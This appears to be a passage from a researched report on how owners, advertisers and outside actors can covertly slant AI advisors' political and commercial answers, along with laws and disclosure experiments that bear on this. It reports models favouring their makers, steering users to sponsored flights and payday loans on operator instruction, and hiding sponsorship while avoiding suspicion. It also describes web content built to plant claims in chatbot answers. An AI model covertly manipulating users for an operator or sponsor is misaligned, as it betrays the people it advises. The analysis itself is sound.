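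Finke and Casper scored models' favouritism towards their makers on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no clear favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, although they had few stories about Alibaba and DeepSeek.

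These scores are low, but no model that people would want to use could score near 1. Grok 4.3 gave one of the more biased answers after reading a blog post about an earlier Grok consulting Musk's opinions. When asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI, it replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency.

Finke and Casper don't know why this happens. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training on text its own employees wrote. A model that can identify its maker might also develop this bias without anyone encouraging it. The newest models from all four companies showed the least bias, which may be progress or may mean newer models are better at detecting tests.

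Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, raise the broader concern that someone could train a model to serve a hidden party's interests.

### Grok's changing instructions

A system prompt is much easier to change than a trained model, and the best-documented political changes to a chatbot are edits to Grok's.

In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, confirmed the change, which the company blamed on an unauthorised edit. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. IT-Online reports that xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, this time one meant to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to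 an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the May edit had got around the company's review process.

Both edits were deliberate attempts to change political answers, but only xAI's own account is available on whether anyone senior at the company wanted them. Users noticed the May edit because it affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

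Afterwards, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which let outsiders follow the next changes, in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that a new prompt told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune said it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

Musk's involvement is easier to see in one case. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

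The New York Times measured the wider effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under each of the system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If the underlying model stayed the same, any consistent difference must have come from the prompts. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Later edits brought Grok closer to neutral again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

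An owner can shift an assistant's politics with a few sentences, but not precisely. A third of Grok's answers moved left, which Musk presumably didn't want, since he had complained that it was too "woke".

Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's posts on X before answering political questions. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* suggests that hidden instructions or training might have caused this. xAI said instead that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt to stop this. If xAI's explanation is right, an owner's views can reach users without the owner asking for it.

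Even an instruction to be neutral gives the company some control. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces an xAI system prompt for Grok 4. When the wording of a subjective political question forced a partisan answer, the prompt allowed Grok to ignore the user's restrictions and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". This could protect a user from a loaded question, but it could also keep a voter who asks for the best case for a school tax from getting it.

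Publishing a prompt reveals less when the model changes too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers from February 2026 with Grok 4.3's from July. The newer version took different positions on abortion and was more willing to answer conservatives. Outsiders can't determine whether xAI intended this, and they can't repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available. Readers of a published prompt also have to trust that the company is using it.

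### Web pages written for chatbots

An advisor that searches the web can pass on the views of people with no connection to the company that runs it. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, found that chatbots barely mentioned his priorities when voters asked about him. He published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, and chatbots began linking his personal background to his policy goals. Digital Trends, which retells the story from The New York Times, points out that an accurate campaign page is not sinister.

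This may even help voters, since the advisor would otherwise have known almost nothing about Lloyd. But his page also let him influence how an apparently independent advisor described him, and the advisor might say less about an opponent who hadn't written one.

The same approach works for false claims. A BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post in which he claimed to be the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating parts of it, though Claude was not. His post had no competition because nobody else had written about the subject. A false claim about a candidate for a water board might also have little competition, whereas one about a presidential candidate would compete with thousands of other pages. Google has since extended its spam rules to cover attempts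 to distort its AI answers.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers and are awkward to use, the nonprofit suggested that they exist partly to get into the data that AI models learn from and search. This inference is plausible, but it does not prove what the operators intend.

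Researchers also disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, sometimes to debunk their claims. The two tests used different questions, and some of NewsGuard's were designed to elicit the false claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to a lack of reliable sources on some subjects, which is also why the hot dog story spread so easily.

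A political imbalance in an answer doesn't show that anyone planted it. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe invented five voters, each with the positions of a different party. Digital Trends reports that when ChatGPT was given a detailed profile matching the opposition party Tisza, it failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of tests. It recognised the views of the governing party, Fidesz, much more consistently. This imbalance would have suited the government, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had ordered it. As with the Dutch local parties, ChatGPT may have had too little information about Tisza, whose rapid rise began only in 2024.

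### Labelled ads and altered answers

An advertiser can pay to place a labelled message beside an answer or to change the answer itself. The main AI companies say they sell only the labelled messages.

Some users on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan see ads below its answers. OpenAI says it labels the ads clearly, separates them visually and doesn't let them influence the answers. When it announced the ads in January 2026, it said it would not show them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how the system worked as of May 2026: advertisers took part in an auction and paid per thousand displays or per click, and OpenAI chose among them mainly by how relevant their ads were to the conversation. It could also use the person's past chats and responses to ads.

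In a typical auction of this kind, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a department store bids $4 a click and scores 0.5, while a bicycle shop bids $3 and scores 0.9. The bicycle shop wins by 2.7 to 2.0. It pays only enough to match the runner-up's 2.0, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 a click. An ad that fits the conversation can therefore beat one with a higher bid, so the company has a financial reason to learn what its users want.

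Anthropic has said that Claude will remain free of ads. It has promised not to place sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence Claude's answers or take payment to have Claude mention other companies' products that the user hasn't asked about. This removes one reason to slant answers but leaves another, the company's interest in its own reputation. Users also can't check either company's claim about its answers.

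There is no public evidence that a political party has paid to change a chatbot's answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might one day favour the party that paid the company or the one its owners prefer. Experiments with commercial sponsorship suggest that many models would do so if instructed.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but didn't require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Each customer could take either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

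When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, the models often mentioned a sponsored alternative, and some described it more favourably or left out its price. They didn't lie about the flights, but they frequently didn't disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues then told the models to consider only the customer's interests. This helped with many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in most conditions, in some cases over 90% of the time. A company that gives its assistant a well-meaning instruction therefore has to test how the instruction affects the assistant's behaviour.

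Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the study with ten openly available models and two of the original ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short request. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
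|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title overstates the table's effect, because the request for one also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The request to disregard sponsorship is a better test because it didn't specify the answer, and it worked nearly as well. But customers would think to make that request only if they already suspected sponsorship.

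A voter would find it harder to defend themselves this way. The customer's message already contained every flight, and the model could simply compare them by price. Positions on abortion can't be compared so simply, and a voter who asks for a neutral table of a ballot measure's effects can't tell whether the advisor has left out a row.

The percentages also depend on which model judges the answers. Maier and colleagues found that the same replies from the open models contained sponsored recommendations 47% of the time according to one judge and 71% according to another. The customer's requests reduced the percentage about as much whichever judge they used.

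In another test, a user described being in financial distress to an assistant that had been instructed in its system prompt to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named a payday lender in all 200 conversations, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These models are older or weaker than today's leading ones, but GPT-5.1 also recommended a payday loan 71% of the time in the original study. Evidently, an operator can get many models to do something that obviously harms the user, so there is little reason to expect them to resist an instruction to add a mild political slant.

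### What an advisor knows about its user

Whoever controls the advisor can use its stored knowledge of users to tailor the other routes to each person. That knowledge doesn't favour a party or a product by itself.

There is no published case of a company using an advisor's memory to influence someone's politics, but companies do use conversations commercially. OpenAI uses past chats. Qiu and Mei note that Meta may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see across its platforms. Microsoft's Copilot chooses ads using the whole current conversation.

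Models can also treat users differently without being asked to. In the flight experiment, they recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, although the system prompt hadn't told them to consider wealth. This could be considerate, since overpaying hurts a wealthy customer less, but the model is still using what it has inferred about customers to decide whom the sponsor can profit from.

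In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, simulated users revealed their views on abortion in conversation, then asked about gun control. Grok's answers on guns reflected the user's views on abortion, while the other systems' answers didn't.

Stored memory is the hardest route for an outsider to examine. Many services let users read and delete their memories, but the list doesn't show which ones affected an answer. An auditor would need the user's history as well as their question, and few people would want to hand over a year of private conversations.

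### Why answers alone don't reveal the route

An auditor who finds a consistent slant still can't identify its source from the answers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves this for a simple case. Suppose a model describes a new regulation as a safeguard half the time and as a burden half the time. Its operator adjusts the probabilities as the model writes, raising the share of "safeguard" answers to 75%. Another company trains a model that gives 75% "safeguard" answers without any adjustment. Both services produce the same answers at the same rates, so no number of questions will distinguish them.

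The result makes responsibility for the slant harder to assign, though it doesn't prevent anyone from detecting it. An operator can blame the developer, a developer can blame the training text, and an outsider can't tell who is right. The result also limits what a company can prove by having its model audited, because the model is only one part of the service. Camargo suggests using technical means to certify that users are talking to the same system the auditors examined. Investigators could also demand the company's prompts and training records, or staff could disclose them.

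### Laws and policies that limit controllers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

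This ban might well cover a company that quietly steered people in financial distress towards ruinous loans. It probably wouldn't cover a lopsided summary of a school tax, because a regulator would have to show that the summary changed someone's decision and caused significant harm, which the Act associates mainly with health and finances. An accidental slant would also be hard to describe as a purposefully manipulative technique.

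**EU rules on political advertising.** Since October 2025, anyone who publishes a political advertisement in the EU must label it and identify who paid for it. Online advertisers may use personal data to target political messages only with people's explicit consent for that purpose, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions.

If a party paid a company to slant its advisor's answers, the rules would almost certainly require a label, even in a private conversation. They might also apply to an owner who slanted the answers for free, because they cover messages that an organisation produces itself if it designs them to influence a vote. They don't cover accidental slants. Their main weakness is that a company willing to sell secret influence is unlikely to label it, so someone else has to discover the arrangement.

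President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into these models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

On its face, this describes a quiet slant fairly well, but it applies to models the government buys, not to the consumer apps citizens talk to. It may still affect those apps indirectly, because a company might not want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public.

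**Companies' own policies** come closest to covering the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, forbids steering users towards the assistant's own agenda and counts selective emphasis and omission as steering. Prem and Kshirsagar report that Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms, present several perspectives where there is no consensus and avoid unsolicited persuasion. Both companies also restrict campaigns' use of their models. OpenAI prohibits political ads and targeting voters individually, and Anthropic prohibits automated campaign messages.

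A company can rewrite such a policy at any time, and outsiders can test the advisor's answers but can't see how the company applies the policy. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include breaking a public promise, but it would first need evidence that the company had done so. Policies can also conflict. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be even-handed, but also to take care that its own actions don't harm Anthropic's reputation. They suggest that companies explicitly require their models to be impartial about their makers and to disclose the conflict of interest.

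**A duty of loyalty.** Some legal scholars want to require companies to act in the interests of the people who depend on them. In 2016, Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", like doctors and lawyers, who may not use what clients tell them against those clients. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies should be barred from using people's data or designing services in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

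The idea suits a personal advisor better than the social networks these scholars mostly had in mind, because users do ask an advisor for advice. Such a duty would cover deliberate slant in a private conversation, even if nobody had paid for it or could prove significant harm. It could also require reasonable care to prevent accidental slant, as doctors must take care to avoid mistakes. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. This is a serious problem for a service that depends on advertising, but less so for one funded by subscriptions. It is also unclear what loyalty requires in politics. A user's best interest in a tax question depends on their values, so a court could more easily condemn a hidden purpose than decide which summary was fair.

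### When neutrality rules become political control

A neutrality rule requires someone to decide what counts as neutral, and a government that does so gains influence over every advisor the rule covers. The American order, for instance, gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts AI, and has no comparable example from the right. A company that wanted federal contracts could reasonably conclude that leaning left was riskier than leaning right.

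Officials can also use ordinary consumer law to steer an advisor. In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to compare the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Such a ranking is a matter of opinion, so there was no correct answer for the companies to misrepresent.

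American courts may prevent the government from going much further. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that it isn't the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers have the same protection.

The objection is strongest against rules about what an advisor may say on abortion or immigration. It is much weaker against a rule requiring companies to publish their standing instructions on political subjects and disclose who has paid to influence an answer, because officials could enforce that rule without judging the answers. Such a rule would have exposed the February and May edits to Grok immediately, though it would have done nothing about a slant that came from training.

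## Why influence from an advisor is harder to notice than propaganda

Propaganda means political messages that an organisation spreads widely to win people over. Voters usually recognise a campaign advertisement, its most open form, as an attempt to influence them. They have less reason to suspect an advisor's answer, even when someone has slanted it.

### A campaign leaflet and an advisor's answer

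Suppose a campaign group sends every home in town a leaflet in favour of a school tax. One voter throws it away and asks an AI advisor about the tax instead. The advisor's operator has told it to favour the tax, so the voter gets a lopsided summary.

| | Campaign leaflet | Slanted answer from an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sponsor | The leaflet carries the group's name | The voter sees only the advisor's name |
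| Expected motive | To win votes for the tax | To help the voter |
| Who began the exchange | The campaign | The voter |
| Who else sees the message | The whole town | Nobody, and other users may get different answers |
| Whether a rival can reply | Opponents can read the leaflet and answer it in public | Opponents don't know what the advisor wrote |

Lachman draws a similar contrast with billboards and used-car salesmen, where the motive is obvious and people can walk away. He adds that societies often rely on journalists and public outcry to expose dishonest campaigns, which only works if other people can see the messages. The company running the service may well keep a record of the conversation, so Lachman goes too far when he writes that a personalised message leaves no trace, but journalists and rival campaigns can't read that record.

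Some propaganda also hides its sponsor, such as a website that secretly works for a foreign government. But anyone can read the site's articles, which is why researchers could count what the Pravda network publishes. One advantage of an advisor over a leaflet is that the voter can ask it what the other side thinks. Opponents of the tax can publish web pages for advisors to find, as the Missouri candidate Dustin Lloyd did, but they would have to guess which claims to answer.

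No published study appears to have directly compared a long-used advisor with propaganda. The argument that an advisor's influence is harder to notice therefore depends on these differences, a theory from consumer research, and experiments with unfamiliar chatbots.

### How people recognise persuasion

Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness of attempts to persuade them and of the methods used. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with advertisers and salespeople. Isaac and Calder (2025) write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the model has become more important since.

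People learn to recognise persuasion tactics over time. A shopper who sees "offer ends tonight" may at first treat it as useful information. If the same offer is still there a week later, the shopper realises that the deadline was meant to hurry them. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. From then on, a deadline makes the shopper think about what the seller wants, and perhaps wait. Shoppers don't defend themselves in this way against a tactic they haven't learned to recognise.

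Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) tested this in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, using a tactic that hardly anyone recognises. Earlier research had found that merely asking people whether they intend to do something desirable makes them more likely to do it. The researchers asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a sponsor's name. A separate group rated how much each kind of question seemed intended to persuade.

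| Question about flossing | Seemed intended to persuade (1 to 7) | Times students flossed that week |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | – | 6.4 |
| No sponsor named | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| From the American Dental Association | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| From a dental manufacturers' association | 5.9 | 1.8 |

The question increased flossing, but it reduced flossing when students saw that it came from someone with products to sell. A question about fatty foods lost most of its effect when it came from fruit growers, though it didn't backfire. The students reported their own behaviour, and a fall from 6.4 to 1.8 is so large that it is hard to accept as reported. In further experiments, Williams and colleagues found that people corrected for the influence only when they had enough attention available. Teaching them that such questions are a persuasion tactic also weakened the effect.

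A voter who asks an advisor about the school tax has started the conversation and chosen the subject, and wants the answer for their own reasons. The answer lacks the signs people have learned to associate with political persuasion, such as a slogan, a party logo or a stranger at the door. If the answer is slanted by leaving out a fact, the voter has no visible tactic to recognise. Voters are also unlikely to learn from experience to spot such omissions, because they seldom find out about them. And someone who consults an advisor to save time may not have the attention needed to guard against manipulation.

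This is an inference from the theory. None of the experiments described here compared conversations started by the user with conversations started by the persuader.

### Steering readers towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often people notice when a chatbot steers them. In the experiment, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest asked a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

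Software picked a random fifth of the books that participants saw and marked them as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search page and one chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other chatbots had instructions to promote the sponsored books.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as favoured that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

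| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with orders to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

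Only 22% of participants with the ordinary promoting chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books, so people's main difficulty was noticing any bias at all.

Both unlabelled promoting chatbots had instructions to keep the sponsorship secret, but one also had to avoid raising suspicion, which made it less persuasive. It raised sponsored choices about 21 points above chance, compared with 41 points for the other. Detection accuracy also fell by about half, so the discreet chatbot didn't steer more people for each person who detected it. A company might still prefer it, because fewer customers would have grounds to complain.

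Participants detected the search page's placement even less often than the chatbots' promotion, but 22.4% isn't significantly different from chance, so the placement had hardly any influence to detect. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a large share of people without most of them noticing, but it doesn't show that chatbot promotion is harder to notice than older kinds.

Salvi and colleagues then had three AI models label the persuasion techniques in the 1,207 conversations with promoting chatbots. The ordinary promoting chatbot praised sponsored books almost every time and rarely lied outright about them. But the best predictors of a user choosing a sponsored book were caveats or warnings about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones, and perfunctory descriptions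 were 42 points more common. The chatbots chose their own techniques, so this doesn't prove that these two influenced users' choices. If they did, a user who watches only for excessive praise would miss them. An advisor could likewise favour one candidate by describing the other in a single dull sentence.

Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the ways they had chosen it. Most didn't change their minds when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points among people whose chatbot had promoted books, and by one point among people who had used the search page.

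Choosing a book differs from voting because someone choosing between five novels has no reason to resist a recommendation, while many voters have a party and firm opinions to defend. The sponsored books were also as likely as any others to suit the reader, so participants lost little by being steered towards them. A voter with no opinion about a water board may be in much the same position as the book buyer, but a voter choosing a president probably isn't. The experiment also lasted only a single session, and Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could either strengthen the influence or make people more sceptical.

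The detection figures also depend on what people were asked. Some people who saw a "Sponsored" label may not have counted open promotion as bias, which would help explain why accuracy was only 35% even with the label on the screen. In the earlier political experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of people who used a partisan chatbot recognised its bias, but there was no sign that recognising it protected them.

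### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. A week earlier, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive.

They had 1,500 British adults rate their support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rate it again. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence and had orders not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers told everyone that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the disclosure varied:

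| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A card and banner identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

Labeling the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference, although 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it. They learned nothing new from it, since nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without a label. Of the people who saw no label, 30% wrongly remembered seeing one.

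The fuller disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had been told to hide its aim. It halved the chatbot's influence. Afterwards, people who saw it scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. They argued more with the chatbot in their heads and found it more manipulative, but weren't significantly angrier. This is what Friestad and Wright's theory predicts. However, the researchers measured these reactions after opinions had changed, so the results can't show that the reactions caused the smaller change.

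Participants who saw no disclosure moved by 12.6 points even though they knew a campaign was involved. Naming the sponsor may therefore have little effect unless people also think about what the sponsor wants from the conversation. Participants may have had good reasons to accept some of the arguments, so the 6.3-point shift that remained after full disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that disclosure failed.

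Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested notices that disclosed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its order to conceal together, so nobody knows which of the three mattered most. People may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot was supposed to deceive them. A more honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. They also chose 60 policies on which an earlier experiment had found people relatively easy to persuade. They warn that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices, which seems likely with an advisor someone uses every day.

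### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Disclosure halved the chatbot's influence in the British experiment. In the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The chatbot had raised sponsored choices by about 41 points, so the labels might have removed more than a third of its influence or none at all. The two results are therefore closer than the significance test alone suggests. The researchers also recruited the people who saw labels about three weeks after those who didn't.

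The disclosures differed in content as well. The book buyers learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, but not how or that it had orders to push them hard, while the British participants read the actual orders. Salvi and colleagues suggest that their labels showed buyers which books were promoted but didn't help them recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. A label also can't supply missing information, so a buyer who knows that one book is sponsored still has only a dull paragraph about each of the others.

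People may also resist more when they have something to defend. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and tried to persuade them to accept the consensus among economists. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

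The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%, and a milder one reduced it by 23%. Both worked better than a general notice that AI systems have biases which companies try to correct. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than simply dismissing ChatGPT. In the earlier account of trust, a listener who suspects a slant should give an endorsement less weight. These participants did so, apparently by arguing with it.

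These findings suggest that disclosure works best when it reveals a motive that conflicts with the listener's own. A chatbot that favours the other party threatens the listener in a way that a sponsored novel hardly does. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure made opponents of a policy angrier or more argumentative than it made supporters, which is some evidence against this explanation.

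The American experiment also shows that warnings about bias can keep people from correcting a misconception. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and argued for positions that most economists accept. Without a warning, 34% of participants abandoned their misconception completely, but with the strongest warning only 22% did. A politician could therefore accuse a chatbot of bias to keep supporters from believing accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison also suggest that chatbots may owe some of their influence to seeming neutral. If so, an advisor with a reputation for neutrality would be more useful to a hidden sponsor than one that people already consider partisan.

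### Penalties for outreach by AI

People think less of political campaigns that use AI to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. The table shows the differences on seven-point scales.

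| Judgement | AI instead of a person | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.58 (US), −0.55 (UK) | −0.50 (US), −0.57 (UK) |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 (US), +0.27 (UK) | +0.87 (US), +0.79 (UK) |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 (US), +0.48 (UK) | +0.38 (US), +0.40 (UK) |
| Willingness to take part | No significant difference | −0.23 (UK), not significant in the US |

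People thought worse of the campaign if it used AI or if it tried to persuade, but doing both wasn't worse than the two effects added together. Using AI didn't make people less willing to take part, so disapproval may not keep them out of such conversations. However, they were reacting to a description, and might feel differently after a pleasant chat. In the later British experiment, labelling a live chatbot as AI didn't make people judge the campaign more harshly, probably because they already knew what it was. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions led to harsher judgments and more support for penalties against the campaign.

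An advisor's slanted answer avoids both penalties as long as nobody recognises it as outreach, so a campaign has a reason to prefer hidden influence to an honest chatbot with its name on it. If the influence is exposed, however, people may punish the sponsor and the company. How much this risk deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught.

### Slants that show only in aggregate

A user judges an advisor by the political answers they have personally received, which may be too few to reveal a slant. Suppose each user asks ten questions about local measures, and a balanced advisor's answers favour each side equally often, while a slanted advisor's answers favour one side 60% of the time. With the slanted advisor, 17% of users would see at least eight answers favour that side, but so would 5% of users with the balanced one. Most users of the slanted advisor would see nothing unusual,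 while some users of the balanced one would suspect a slant that doesn't exist.

An auditor who collected 1,000 answers would find the slant much easier to detect. About 600 of the slanted advisor's answers would favour one side, while a balanced advisor's count would rarely fall outside the range of roughly 470 to 530.

The operator could make this harder by slanting answers only for some people. If it slanted them for 5% of users, such as undecided voters in one district, the overall share would be 50.5%. An auditor who sampled all users at random would need nearly 80,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of statistical significance. About 200 answers would be enough if the auditor used accounts that resembled those voters. Auditors therefore have to guess whom an operator might target and imitate those people convincingly, which is difficult when the advisor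 has years of conversations with its real users.

In the book experiment, few shoppers noticed anything, yet the 1,207 conversations taken together clearly showed that the chatbots treated sponsored and unsponsored books differently. But Salvi and colleagues knew which books were sponsored, and because software had picked them at random, sponsorship was almost certainly the cause of any consistent difference in treatment. An outside auditor would have neither advantage. If an advisor often attached warnings to one party's proposals, the auditor would still have to determine whether those proposals deserved them.

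The companies hold the best evidence. They could have AI models read users' conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, and count how often the political answers favour each side, but outsiders would have to trust the company's count. Salvi and colleagues want independent auditors to examine system prompts as well as behaviour, and propose separating the part of a service that makes recommendations from its commercial aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could publish a false one. An auditor who could see the real instructions could compare them with the published ones.

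Users can check for omissions by asking several advisors the same question. Suppose each advisor fails half the time to mention that the school tax has no end date. If their omissions are independent, a voter who asks two advisors will miss this fact 25% of the time, and a voter who asks three will miss it about 13% of the time. But if the omissions have a common cause, such as a gap in the web pages that all three advisors rely on, asking more advisors may add almost nothing.

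Asking advisors from different companies is most useful against a slant that one company has introduced, such as xAI's edits to Grok, because its competitors have no reason to copy it. If one advisor's summary of a ballot measure includes a fact that another's omits, the voter can check the text of the measure. If the summaries differ only in emphasis, the voter can't tell from comparing them which one, if either, is fair.

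## How far AI conversations move opinions and votes

A hidden slant affects an election only if it changes what people think or how they vote. Researchers have measured such changes in experiments with tens of thousands of people. In most of them, a chatbot argued for one side in a single conversation with a stranger. The results show how far a conversation can move opinions when people pay attention to it, but a familiar advisor may move them more or less.

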